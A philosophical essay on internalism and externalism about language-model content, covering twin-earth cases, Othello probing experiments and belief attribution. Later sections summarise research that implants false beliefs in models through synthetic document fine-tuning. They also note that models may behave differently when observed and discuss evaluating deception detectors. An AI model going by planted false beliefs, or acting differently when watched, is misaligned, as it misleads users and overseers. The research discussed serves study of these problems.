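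Later training may not connect a model to the world as firmly as this suggests. Raters reward answers they think are true, so a model might acquire the function of saying what raters will approve of. Tasks whose results a computer can check avoid this problem, but many of them involve mathematics or programming, and the validity of a proof doesn't depend on whether water is H₂O or XYZ.

Twin models could be identical after this training, since raters on the two planets would approve of the same answers about "water" and the weights would change in the same way. But if ratings do give functions to a model's states, those functions could differ, because the answers that raters approved on Earth were successful answers about H₂O.

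Theories of this kind make a system's past essential to what it represents. In Donald Davidson's 1987 Swampman example, lightning strikes a swamp and accidentally produces a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a man. The duplicate talks and behaves just as the man would, but these theories imply that its states represent nothing, because nothing in it has evolved or been learned and so its states have no functions. Many people find this implication hard to believe.

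The corresponding case for language models is a file of random numbers that happens to match the weights of a trained model. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* holds that such a model would not be telling anyone truths, even though its answers would be the same as the trained model's. An ordinary copy of a trained model is different because it comes from the original and inherits its history. Two files on one computer could therefore contain the same numbers, but only one would contain a model whose words refer.

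Landau and Keren favour a reply from the philosopher Nicholas Shea. Shea accepts that Swampman's states represent nothing at first, but thinks they can begin to once he interacts with his surroundings and learns from his successes and failures. On this view, functions can come from learning or design as well as from evolution, so it doesn't matter that language models never evolved. But unlike Swampman, the accidental model has fixed weights, so it might answer questions for years without acquiring functions in this way, unless someone trained it further or it learned enough within a single conversation.

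### Images, tools and action

Many current models also take in images, search the web and operate software. When a camera photographs a lake, light from the water causes the pattern of numbers the model receives, whether or not anyone has described the lake. This answers the complaint that a model has contact with things only through words.

Training a model on images as well as text doesn't remove the twin cases. XYZ looks just like water, so cameras on the two planets would record the same images, and training on them would still produce the same weights. But the difference in content between the two models would have a new source, because a model trained on pictures of lakes has its own causal connection to H₂O or XYZ, as Oscar and his twin do, in addition to the one it inherits from writers.

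Suppose engineers carry the Earth model to Twin Earth, show it a photograph of a lake there, and ask what the lake contains. Its answer is "water". A Putnam-style externalist will say that this is false, as it would be for a human traveller, because the model got the word from Earth. But if the model adds "this lake looks calm", "this lake" refers to the lake on Twin Earth. If the engineers keep training the model on local texts and pictures, its word "water" may gradually come to refer to XYZ, as in the slow-switching thought experiment. If its weights stayed fixed, this gradual change would not happen, although someone could tell the model during a conversation that the local word has a different meaning.

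Tools can make twin models differ internally. If each model can order a chemical analysis of what its planet calls "water", one will receive a report of H₂O and the other of XYZ. Their activations will then differ, though their weights are the same, and they may give different answers. Someone who knows what each model's word refers to can predict its answer before the report arrives. McClamrock made the same point about Oscar's drive to Cleveland. Wide content helps little in predicting a model that only continues text, since the text it receives is enough to explain what it writes next. Wide content is more useful when the model can investigate things and act on what it finds.

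When a model can act, training can also reward something other than people's approval. If a model controls a pump and is rewarded in training for keeping a tank full, it succeeds only when there is liquid in the tank, whatever anyone says about it. States that help it do this could acquire the function of indicating the liquid's level, the kind of function Shea's theory requires. But the pump would work equally well with H₂O and XYZ. An externalist can say the state represents whichever liquid was in the tank during training, while an internalist can say it represents only a liquid of a certain depth, just as Segal said that Burge's two men both see a "crackdow".

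## Whether a language model's attitudes are fixed by its internal states

An internalist thinks that the two models trained on text from before 1750 share any attitudes they have, or at least everything about those attitudes that explains what they write, because their weights are the same. On this view, the content of a model's thought about water depends on how the model's internal states interact, not on which liquid filled the lakes when people wrote the corpus.

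### Meaning as relations among states

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) defended a view of this kind against a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in which an octopus learns to use words by eavesdropping on two people's conversation. The octopus may use "coconut" fluently, but its fluency won't help it work out which object is a coconut. Bender and Koller concluded that a system that learns only from text cannot acquire meanings.

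Piantadosi and Hill replied that this assumes that reference determines meaning. "Perpetual motion machine" refers to nothing, but we understand it. They also argued that the concept of a postage stamp depends on its relations to payment, letters and delivery. A stamp is roughly something you pay for and attach to a letter to have it delivered. We can therefore see that stamps could be made of clear glass or be larger than a house, and that intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps, even though nobody considered these cases when learning the word. When credit cards became a form of payment, people knew at once that they could buy stamps with them.

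This is a version of the conceptual role theory that supplied the internal half of Block's two-factor account. If meaning lies in the relations among internal states, one has to examine those states to show that a model lacks it, and cannot just point to the model's architecture, training data or objective. Piantadosi and Hill thought that a model could learn conceptual roles from text because people's own conceptual roles shaped what they wrote. Similarly, an astronomer can develop a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity produces them.

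The stamp example shows that we don't learn a concept by surveying the things it applies to. It leaves open whether the world helps fix what a concept is about, and Putnam designed the water example to show that it sometimes does. Piantadosi and Hill accepted that reference matters for some concepts and treated it as one optional aspect of a concept's role. But a role that includes reference to H₂O is no longer internal, because, like Harman's long-armed roles, it can differ between twins.

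Millière and Buckner raise two further objections. Block's conceptual roles run from sensory input to behaviour, and a language model has neither in any straightforward sense. They also think it is unclear whether correlations learned by predicting tokens amount to inferences or merely simulate them.

The first objection is weaker against models that take in images and operate software. Even so, a model's concept of water has no connection with thirst, so it must play a different role from Oscar's. Piantadosi and Hill claimed only that models capture some aspects of human meaning, and they expected perception and agency to add more. The internalist can therefore say that a model shares its contents with its twin without saying that it shares them with us.

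As for the second objection, the fact that a model learned its states from statistics does not settle how those states now interact. Researchers can test whether changing one state changes others in the way that changing a premise should change a conclusion. If it does, the model's states have at least part of an inferential role. Some philosophers would require more than this. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (Arai and Tsugawa, 2024) applies Robert Brandom's theory, in which meaning depends on norms of inference that language users hold one another to. Those norms exist among speakers, so this theory does not make meaning internal to a model.

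### Reading off a model's attitudes

Chalmers's *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* proposes that researchers try to work out a machine's propositional attitudes from its internal mechanisms. Knowing which concepts are active is not enough, because a system in which the concepts of killing and of humans are active might be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Identifying a whole proposition is not enough either, because believing that a war has started is very different from having a war as a goal.

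Chalmers's long-term aim is "thought logging", a running record of a system's most important attitudes. For a chess program, the log might contain the goal of winning, then a judgement with probability 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, and then the goal of making that move. To avoid arguing about whether machines have minds, he allows "generalized" attitudes that don't require a mind. A thermostat could have these, since it represents the current temperature and aims at a target temperature.

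The project descends from a problem David Lewis set in 1974, which was to work out what a man called Karl believes, what he desires and what his words mean, given all the physical facts about him. Nobody has all the physical facts about a person, but researchers can know nearly everything about a model's weights and calculations. Externalism creates a difficulty because those facts are the same for both 1750 models.

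Chalmers suggests three ways of dealing with this:

1. The interpreter can use facts about the environment as well as facts about the machine.
2. The interpreter can settle for narrow content, which Chalmers thinks is enough for many of the purposes of interpretability.
3. The interpreter can use environmental facts where they are available and otherwise replace a word like "water" with a description like "the clear liquid around here".

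The first is often easy in practice, because engineers know which planet they are on. The hard part is deciding which environmental facts matter, which theories of reference disagree about. The second needs a way to find narrow contents, which on Chalmers's own account depend on what a thinker ought to conclude about each way the world might turn out to be. A researcher could describe such possibilities to a model and record its answers, but would learn only what the model does conclude, not what it ought to conclude. The third gives an odd result for a model that knows only text, since it is hard to say which lakes are "around here" for a program in a data centre. A better description might be "the liquid that the writers of my training texts called 'water'". Both 1750 models could share it, and it would pick out H₂O for one and XYZ for the other.

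### What probing and intervention measure

Chalmers thinks most theories of content hold that what a state represents depends on what it carries information about, how the system uses it, or both. Researchers test for information by probing and for use by intervention. The standard example of both methods involves a small model from 2022 that learned to play the board game Othello.

Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A list of moves doesn't directly show the colour of each disc, because a disc may have changed colour several times since it was placed.

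Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, proceeded as follows:

1. They trained a model on 20 million games, each a list of squares such as "F4, D6". The moves were legal but otherwise random, and nobody gave the model the rules or showed it a board.
2. They ran the model on new games and recorded its activations after each move.
3. They trained a probe, a separate and much smaller network, to predict from those activations alone whether each square was black, white or empty.
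4. They altered the activations until the probe's answer for one square changed.
5. They let the model finish its calculation and compared its predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board.

The model's top-ranked move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. It had not simply memorised games, because when Li and colleagues removed from the training data every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, the rate rose only to 0.02 per cent. The best probe misclassified 1.7 per cent of squares, compared with roughly 26 per cent for probes of an untrained network.

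Intervention was necessary because a probe may find information that the model never uses. To measure its effect, Li and colleagues took as many of the model's top predictions as there were legal moves on the altered board, then counted the illegal moves included and the legal ones left out. The table compares these errors with the errors the model made without intervention. It includes results from *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023), which presents a simpler way to edit the same model.

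| Study | Change to the board | Errors without the edit | Errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | one square, giving a position that legal play can reach | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Li and colleagues | one square, giving a position that legal play cannot reach | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Nanda and colleagues | one disc changes colour | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Nanda and colleagues | one disc disappears | 2.73 | 0.02 |

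The impossible positions are the strongest evidence, because the model's predictions fit them almost perfectly even though no game in the model's training data could have led to them.

Nanda and colleagues later found that from about the middle of the game, the model often arrived at the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one in which the full board became readable. It still seemed to use the board late in the game, because editing its representation of the board in those positions changed the moves as expected. Millière and Buckner report research suggesting that the model works out the board with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single procedure. These heuristics are many separate rules that each cover a small part of the board and sometimes conflict, but together usually give the right answer. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) looks for such rules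 in individual neurons, but still describes the model as first updating a board and then choosing moves.

A belief about the board does not seem to be a single, discrete item in the machine, but conceptual role theory does not require it to be. The theory requires that states interact in roughly the right way, and the editing results show that these do. Dennett would expect an interpretation in terms of a board to be approximate in any case.

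The Othello model had 25 million parameters and a vocabulary of 60 moves, so it is weak evidence by itself about today's systems. Researchers have since found related structures in models trained on ordinary text. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), probes can recover the coordinates of cities and the dates of historical events from Llama-2. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe 2025 work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, in which many of the same internal features were active for a concept whether the text was in English, French or Chinese. When the model wrote verse, features for a rhyming word became active before it wrote the line that ended with that word.

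### Whether the probe supplies the interpretation

Such experiments may discover what a model's states are about, or the researchers may be supplying the interpretation themselves. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates the Othello result with an unseen listener who hears two people calling out their moves and begins to call out legal moves too. The players look and find two sorts of seeds laid out in a grid that matches their board. They would naturally conclude that the listener has been keeping track of the game, but they recognise the layout because they already have a board to compare it with.

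To train a probe, researchers need the right answers, which they got here by applying the rules of Othello to each list of moves. Goldstein and Levinstein consider the possibility that the model stores only the list of moves and that the probe learns to compute the board from that list. The editing experiments count against this, because a board that existed only in the probe could not affect the model's moves.

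A probe's accuracy also depends on how researchers label the discs. Li and colleagues found that linear probes, which can only add up weighted activations, were wrong about at least 20 per cent of squares, and concluded that the model did not represent the board in a simple linear way. Nanda and colleagues changed the labels from "black" and "white" to "mine" (the player about to move) and "yours" (the opponent). The accuracy of linear probes on the same model rose from about 75 per cent to 99.6 per cent.

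A little arithmetic shows why. Let c be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one. Let m be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. Then

**c = m × t**

A linear probe can read m directly, but it cannot multiply m by t to get c. The two sets of labels carry the same information once we know whose turn it is, so Nanda and colleagues' discovery was about the format in which the model stores the board.

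It is less clear whether the researchers had also discovered a content. The model is not a player, so nothing on the board is its own. "Mine" is a convenient label, but one could also call the state "same colour as the next disc". Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, take the case as a warning that researchers may project their own concepts onto a model. The internalist can reply that any label is acceptable if it fits the state's causes and effects equally well. But then the experiment identifies a role, which we describe in our own words.

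The model's states also had no actual board to be about, because a computer had generated the games at random. Like the world of Winograd's blocks program, the Othello model's world was what Fodor called notional. Unlike Fodor, Li and colleagues could edit the model's internal states to change one feature of that world and observe the effect.

### One structure, many domains

If content is a matter of structure, the structure must fit some things and not others. Suppose a model has three internal states, a, b and c, and a relation R that holds from a to b, from b to c and from a to c. The states could stand for Oslo, Rome and Cairo, with R standing for "is north of", but they could equally stand for three boxes, with R standing for "is larger than".

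The problem remains even if we insist that the states stand for those three cities. Let s be a rule that replaces each city with the next one on the list, so that s(Oslo) = Rome, s(Rome) = Cairo and s(Cairo) = Oslo. We can then define a new relation, "zorth of":

**s(x) is zorth of s(y) ↔ x is north of y**

| Item in the model | Usual reading | Permuted reading |
|---|---|---|
| a | Oslo | Rome |
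| b | Rome | Cairo |
| c | Cairo | Oslo |
| R | is north of | is zorth of |
| a R b | Oslo is north of Rome: true | Rome is zorth of Cairo: true |
| c R a | Cairo is north of Oslo: false | Oslo is zorth of Rome: false |

Every statement keeps its truth value, although each state now stands for a different city. The same can be done with any number of objects and relations, so we cannot tell from structure alone which reading is right.

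Othello provides an example that doesn't depend on an artificial relation like zorth. If we rotate the board 180 degrees, every legal game becomes another legal game. The opening move C5 becomes F4, for example, and D6 becomes E3. We could therefore read the state that we took to be about C5 as being about F4, provided that we reinterpret the model's moves in the same way. This reading fits the editing experiments equally well, because an edit that produces legal moves on the original board also produces legal moves on the rotated one. How people number the board determines which of the two squares "C5" names.

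Most of what people write about is less symmetrical. Piantadosi and Hill mention that researchers have aligned word representations from different languages well enough to translate between them, without knowing beforehand which words matched. This would hardly work if two vocabularies could be lined up equally well in many ways. A model trained on ordinary text also connects "north" with polar bears and "south" with penguins, so an interpreter who swapped the two would have to reinterpret many other words as well.

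Still, a model's internal structure is sometimes not enough to settle what its states represent. In an experiment that Goldstein and Levinstein describe, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3 grids of digits containing a single 1 and asked in which direction the 1 lay. After a few examples, the model could also answer for directions that the examples had not covered, even when the researchers had rotated the grids so that the right answers no longer matched ordinary left and right. The model's system of directions could apparently fit either arrangement, and the examples determined which one it fit.

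Millière and Buckner describe a common reply, that a correspondence between a system and a domain gives content only if the system's success depends on it. This excludes most accidental correspondences but not the rotated board, since the model's success depends equally on both readings. To choose between them, we would have to say what functions the model's states acquired in training, and an internalist cannot appeal to that history.

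Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, proposes that a word refers through a "referential profile", a structured pattern of uses, contrasts, corrections and inferences, rather than through a hook that joins it to one thing. The profile of "Paris" includes its connections with France, the Seine and the Louvre, its contrast with Paris, Texas, and the corrections people make when someone calls it the capital of Germany. Human writing contains traces of this pattern, and training a language model turns them into numerical relations that different contexts activate differently.

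Rhee's proposal helps with the permutation problem because any rival reading of "Paris" has to fit the whole profile. It doesn't solve the problem, since one could reinterpret "France", "capital" and every other word at the same time. On Rhee's account, such a reinterpretation is wrong because the profile came from people who were dealing with Paris. He presents his view as an extension of the externalist idea that models inherit reference from their texts. Much like Block's theory, it combines an internal factor, the profile, with an external one, the profile's origin. The twin models could have numerically identical profiles for "water" that came from people dealing with different liquids.

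How damaging this is depends on what the internalist wants narrow content to determine. An internalist who thinks it should leave open whether a thought is about H₂O or XYZ can accept that the same structure fits both. But narrow content should still determine whether the thought is about a liquid or a set of numbers. To exclude the numbers, the internalist needs something besides structure, such as the experiences Chalmers used in his reply about Mirror Man, and it is an open question whether a language model has experiences.

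### Where the inside of a model ends

Internalism about language models also needs a boundary between what is internal to the model and what is external. Woodfield asked where a thinker stops and the surroundings begin, and the question is harder to answer for a program because it has no skin to mark the boundary.

Chalmers places a model's lasting beliefs in its weights and its active judgements in its activations. Suppose two users talk to copies of one model. One says her cat Felix is at the vet, and the other says her cat Felix is asleep upstairs. If only the weights are internal, the copies are duplicates, and any beliefs they have about Felix are wide just because they depend on the conversation. If activations are internal too, the copies are not duplicates, and the example supports externalism no more than a case of two people who have heard different news.

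Counting the conversation itself as internal would change little. For a model that processes only text,

**activations = f(weights, text so far)**

so two copies with the same weights and the same text have the same activations, apart from small differences in how computers round numbers. The model may choose its next token partly at random, but once it has done so the token becomes part of the text.

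Friedman and Duede treat the conversation as the model's environment. They compare a model's behaviour across conversations with an animal's behaviour across habitats, and they include earlier messages and available tools among the conditions that researchers should vary. Fodor's comparison of the mind to a Turing machine suggests instead that the conversation is part of the model's memory, because it treats the tape that the senses write on as working memory. A conversation resembles both an environment and a memory, since the user and the model both add text to it.

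Weights and activations together seem the best choice of internal states for the dispute about twins. They include everything that affects the next token and leave out the people and things that the text is about. A document that the model could open but hasn't would then be external, like a letter that a person hasn't read.

### Whether the representations are beliefs

Goldstein and Levinstein test language models against five conditions that philosophers have proposed for representation. The conditions require a model's internal states to carry information about the world, affect what the model does, take part in sensible reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from some process of selection. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet all five and therefore have robust internal representations of the world.

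Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether language models have beliefs. Nearly every theory ties belief and desire to action as well as to representation, so they ask whether a model's outputs are stable enough that we can best explain them as attempts to reach goals. They find the behaviour of models in games suggestive but not decisive.

Researchers have found it harder to probe a model for beliefs than for the state of an Othello board. Millière and Buckner describe probes trained to tell true statements from false ones using a model's activations. When Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested such probes on negations of the same statements, the probes did worse than chance. They were apparently detecting something that usually accompanies truth in simple positive sentences. According to Friedman and Duede, later researchers overcame many of these problems and found more general signs of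 truth in larger models.

Friedman and Duede doubt that better probes would settle the matter. Most of the sentences that researchers label "true" are also widely believed by experts, so a probe trained on them may be detecting either truth or expert agreement. A model might also accept a claim without believing it. People do this when they treat something as settled for a practical purpose, as a lawyer may proceed as if her client were innocent. Acceptance guides what we say and do much as belief does, but it varies with the stakes, while belief is supposed to respond to evidence and stay the same across settings. Friedman and Duede would tell the two apart by changing the stakes and the evidence and observing what the model does.

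Friedman and Duede borrow an example from neuroscience. Weakly electric fish sense their surroundings with electric fields, and researchers had studied the fishes' nervous systems by applying signals to the whole body. They did not realise that prey produces much narrower signals until they watched the fish hunt. When they applied narrow signals, they found a filtering mechanism they had missed. Friedman and Duede think that people who study models should likewise begin with behaviour in varied conversations and use it to decide what to look for inside.

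This is good advice about evidence, though behaviour can mislead too. Friedman and Duede acknowledge that a model may act differently when it detects that someone is observing it, and examining its activations might reveal this when its answers do not. Their argument is also compatible with internalism about what fixes a model's attitudes. How a model would respond in every possible conversation depends on its weights, so the twin models share all those dispositions. If one of them merely accepts that water quenches thirst, so does the other, and changing the stakes will not show whether they accept the same thing.

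## Whether a language model's attitudes are fixed by the world its text describes

In August 2022, Kansas voters rejected an amendment that would have removed abortion protections from the state constitution. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained a language model on thousands of invented documents in which the amendment passed. The documents' source world is the actual world, where the amendment failed. Their described world, the way things would be if the documents were true, is one where it passed.

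The two worlds differ for any ordinary training corpus, because people make mistakes, tell lies and write novels. The real London led Conan Doyle to write about London, but only the London he described contains Sherlock Holmes. An ordinary corpus also fails to describe any single world. If C is a corpus, the natural definition of the worlds it describes is

**D(C) = all the possible worlds in which every sentence in C is true**

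If C includes an astronomy textbook and a flat-earth pamphlet, no world makes every sentence true, so D(C) is empty. We could take each document separately, but then the corpus describes a vast number of worlds and we can't tell which of them the model takes to be its own. We could also side with the majority of documents, or with the reliable ones. According to earlier research that Slocum and colleagues cite, models do resolve some conflicts by how often a claim appears or how trustworthy its source looks. But how a model resolves conflicts is a fact about the model that the text doesn't determine.

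Dennett's notional world is the environment that a thinker's internal states fit, so a model's notional world depends on the model's internal states, and the world its text describes is only a candidate for it. A model that simply continues text has to handle many described worlds, since it should treat Holmes as real when continuing a detective story about him but leave him out when continuing a history of London. Once developers have trained it to answer questions as an assistant, it mostly answers in one character, and we can ask what the world is like according to that character.

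### False beliefs about this world or true beliefs about another

If the model trained on the Kansas documents has beliefs, and it now believes the amendment passed, an externalist will say that it has a false belief about Kansas. The name in the documents traces back to people who were dealing with Kansas, and a false sentence about something is still about that thing, as Mandelkern and Linzen argued with Luke's mistake about Peano. Cappelen and Dever point out that on Kripke's view a speaker can even be radically wrong about whom she means by "Napoleon", because this is determined by the history of the name rather than by her opinions.

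Invented names are harder for the externalist to explain. In another set of documents, an economist named Elena Marconi discovers that traders unconsciously favour prices related to the Fibonacci sequence. If her name comes only from a story, it refers to nobody. The Kansas documents call the amendment "Value the Unborn", while the real one was called "Value Them Both". One could say that the new name refers to the real amendment, since the story is an altered account of the real vote, or that it refers to nothing, since most of what the model associates with it is made up.

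An internalist can agree that the belief about Kansas is false. On Chalmers's account, its narrow content is true at scenarios that match the documents and false at the model's actual situation. If a duplicate of the model existed in a world where the documents were accurate, its belief would have the same narrow content and be true. It doesn't follow that our model has a true belief about that other world, just as someone who wrongly thinks it is raining doesn't have a true belief about a world where it is raining.

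An interpretationist asks which attribution makes the best sense of the model. According to *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Davidson allowed the interpreter to use only facts about behaviour. He also recommended interpretations that make most of a subject's beliefs true. The Kansas model presumably still knows a lot about Kansas, so the simplest interpretation is that it is wrong about one vote. If someone trained a model from scratch only on a consistent body of fantasy novels, most of its assertions would be false of our world, and it might make more sense to treat the model as an expert on the novels. An externalist could still say that its word "water" refers to H₂O, because the novelists took that word from ordinary English.

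*Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) rejects both descriptions. It argues that something has beliefs about the world we share only if it can update its beliefs in light of evidence from that world. When Alice looks up Burundi and confirms that it is south of Rwanda, she changes more than her expectations about which words follow which. The paper concludes that a bare language model doesn't meet this condition, because it has no access to the world beyond its text, and that we must look at the larger system containing it. Many current models search the web and read what they find, so researchers can test how they respond to evidence.

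### Editing a single fact

Early attempts to change what a model takes to be true altered its weights directly. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues edited a GPT model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. A later method, AlphaEdit, treats some of the weights as a store of keys and values. The key is the model's activations for the subject, such as the tower, and the edit makes that key retrieve a new value.

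A sentence that puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome leaves much of the described world open. Somebody might have moved it, or Eiffel might have built it there, and something else may or may not stand on its site in Paris. Slocum and colleagues tried to solve this by breaking a longer story into many single-sentence edits. Short sentences such as "the amendment passed by 52 to 48 per cent" didn't make clear which amendment they were about. Longer sentences were a problem because the activations used as the key also carried information about the rest of the sentence. The edited models often picked up one part of a story without the others, and adding more versions of each edit did not reliably help.

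### Documents from a universe where the claim is true

Slocum and colleagues had more success with synthetic document fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is further training of a model that already works, and the synthetic documents are texts that another model writes for the purpose. The procedure was as follows:

1. They wrote a "universe context" for each false claim, a description several paragraphs long of a world where the claim is true. It included supporting evidence and consequences. If gravity follows an inverse cube law, for example, a reader will want to know whether the year has a different length.
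2. A language model proposed types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, then ideas for each type, and then wrote and revised the documents. The main experiments used 40,000 documents per claim, each about 500 tokens long.
3. They added 40,000 ordinary web pages and put a tag at the start of each synthetic document. Without these measures, the model tended to bring up the implanted claim in unrelated conversations.
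4. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, on one claim at a time.

They did this for 24 false claims of four kinds and compared the results with those from AlphaEdit and from prompting, which puts a persuasive statement of the claim in the instructions the model reads before a conversation. They then tested how deeply the model believed each claim.

The first test was generality, meaning whether the model applied the claim in contexts that didn't mention it. A model that believes cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F should use the higher temperature when it writes code for a smart oven. It should also expect bakeries to spend more on maintenance, because hotter ovens wear out sooner. The prompted and fine-tuned models usually passed, except on the most absurd claims, and the edited models usually failed. The fine-tuned models also gave the implanted answer in Spanish,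 Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the documents were in English.

How well the training generalized depended on how varied the documents were. When Slocum and colleagues replaced them with paraphrases of a single description, the model answered direct questions about as well as before but was worse at working out the consequences. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that after training on liberal or conservative conversations, models' political shifts were weaker on questions less related to the training topics, though they still affected a separate task on gender bias.

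The second test measured robustness. The researchers told the model that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense, asked it to find the errors in a passage that supported the claim, and had another model argue against it for four turns. Prompted models often gave up the claim, while fine-tuned models usually kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the opposing model. Longer reasoning made almost no difference. In experiments on six claims, Qwen3-32B, which is trained to reason before it answers, changed sides partway through its reasoning in at most 10 per cent of cases.

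The third test used probes to compare the model's internal states for implanted claims with those for things it had learned normally. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements usually classified the implanted claim as true and the original fact as false, in both prompted and fine-tuned models. For a harder test, the researchers implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a smaller model, added 20 facts they had not implanted, and trained a probe on 59 of the 60 topics to see whether it could classify the remaining one.

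| Kind of claim | Example | Result of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's knowledge ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | the harder probe could not identify any of these claims as false |
| Earlier event | the golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | the harder probe missed three of the five claims |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | mostly robust in conversation, but the harder probe detected it |
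| Obvious falsehood | gravity follows an inverse cube law | often collapsed under scrutiny, and the harder probe detected it |

The obvious falsehoods partly took hold. The model trained on the gravity documents used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but when asked to criticise a text that stated the law, it recognised the law as false. The success with recent events is less impressive because the model found many of these claims plausible before training. In general, the probability that the model assigned to the false answer before training explained about 60 per cent of the variation in how well a claim took hold. Obvious falsehoods also needed more varied documents. For one, the share of answers agreeing with it fell from 80 to 50 per cent when the researchers repeated 2,000 documents instead of using 40,000 different ones.

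A probe might separate implanted claims from ordinary knowledge even if the model believes the claims. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the harder probe may have partly relied on this difference. That probe also seemed to respond to features that are active for hypothetical situations, which more strongly suggests disbelief.

The model's notional world therefore doesn't simply copy the described world, even when all the new documents agree. The clearest evidence comes from an experiment in which each document carried a notice stating that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. A document with this notice no longer presents its claim as true overall. Yet fine-tuning implanted the more plausible claims about as well as before, and the notice weakened belief only in the obvious falsehoods.

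A model may also absorb only part of the world its text describes. *What happens when you train models on false facts* used probes to measure the probability two smaller Llama models assigned to various statements before and after fine-tuning on false instructions for baking cakes.

| Model | Implanted claim | Related claims |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 0.27 → 0.80 | 0.48 → 0.75 |
| 8 billion parameters | 0.09 → 0.47 | 0.47 → 0.45 |

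In the larger model, the probe reading for the claim moved towards "true", but the readings for what would follow from it hardly changed. After training on false claims, the readings for both models also distinguished less sharply between simple truths and falsehoods in general. The falsity of the claims may not fully explain this, since training the larger model on correct mathematics had a similar effect. If these probe readings reflect beliefs, the larger model's notional world combines parts of the old world with parts of the new one.

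### How much evidence a belief is worth

Two thinkers may give the same answer now and respond differently to new evidence. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, studied this with coins. Suppose that someone who starts with no idea how biased a coin is sees k heads in n tosses. The probability she should give to heads on the next toss is

**p = (k + 1) / (n + 2)**

| Evidence so far | Probability of heads | After four more heads |
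|---|---|---|
| 1 head in 2 tosses | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 20 heads in 40 tosses | 0.50 | 0.54 |

Li and colleagues distinguish a belief's content, which is its current prediction, from its weight, which is the number of new observations it is worth. "Evidential weight" is a safer name here, because a model's stored parameters are also called weights. For an ideal reasoner, the evidential weight of a belief based on 64 tosses is 64, whether she saw the tosses one by one or read a summary of the totals.

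The nine language models that Li and colleagues tested, with 8 to 397 billion parameters, did not work like this. The same 64 tosses carried as much weight as 20 to 53 observations when a model read the full record, and 9 to 151 when it read the summary. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. But when a model first wrote out the counts in its reasoning, the tosses carried the weight of 58 to 67 observations in either form. Li and colleagues conclude that the models hold an answer without the evidence for it, and determine their confidence in it by rereading the text.

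Another experiment used steering, which means adding a pattern of numbers to a model's activations to change its answer. In the two smallest models, steering could produce the answer that a long record of tosses would have produced, but sixteen new tosses undid the effect. A neutral passage of the same length did not, so the effect must have been undone by the tosses themselves.

These results limit what we can conclude from a model's answer or from a successful edit of its activations. They don't show that the model's two beliefs differ in content in the sense that matters to Putnam or Fodor, because two people can believe the same thing with different degrees of firmness, and firmness belongs to the attitude rather than its content. The results are a bigger problem for conceptual role theorists. How a state responds to evidence is part of its role, so they have to say whether that part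 fixes content.

Li and colleagues set beliefs through prompts and activations, not through fine-tuning on documents. The closest test for fine-tuned beliefs comes from Slocum and colleagues, who let a fine-tuned model run a web search that returned a detailed account of the truth. The model became much less likely to state the implanted claim. They also gave the original model search results supporting the false claim, and it often abandoned what it had learned in ordinary training. For most kinds of claim, contrary evidence changed implanted beliefs about as much as learned ones, but this may only mean that both models trusted whatever the search returned.

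### Whether the model is playing a role

A model that says the Kansas amendment passed may be playing a part, like an actor playing Macbeth who says he sees a dagger without believing it. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe how hard it is to tell whether a model is role-playing. They gave Gemini, Google's model, prompts that cast it in roles such as a secret service agent with something to hide. It wrote dialogue with stage directions, and when they told it to stop role-playing and describe itself, it almost always said it was Gemini. But when a prompt informed Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very difficult to make it say otherwise. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect, so they think that informing Gemini it was Qwen may have changed what it believed about itself.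 They add that it is also hard to establish what fine-tuned models believe.

Slocum and colleagues compared belief with pretence in three ways. A model told to pretend a claim was true answered direct questions as a believer would, but did much worse when asked to examine its own reasoning. On questions where an answer based on the false claim would cause real harm, the model fine-tuned on documents kept to the claim much more often than the pretending model did, for subtle errors and earlier events. Finally, they fine-tuned a model on conversations in which it was instructed to pretend that a false claim was true. When they removed the instructions, the model no longer stated the claim. Unlike training on documents, which changed what the model said in its ordinary character, this training apparently taught it to pretend.

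One can still say that a fine-tuned model is playing a character who believes the claim. An interpretationist will see no difference between this and believing if the model plays that character when it writes code, makes estimates, argues and faces a harmful request. A realist will ask whether the internal states differ between the two, and the harder probes suggest that they do for the less plausible claims.

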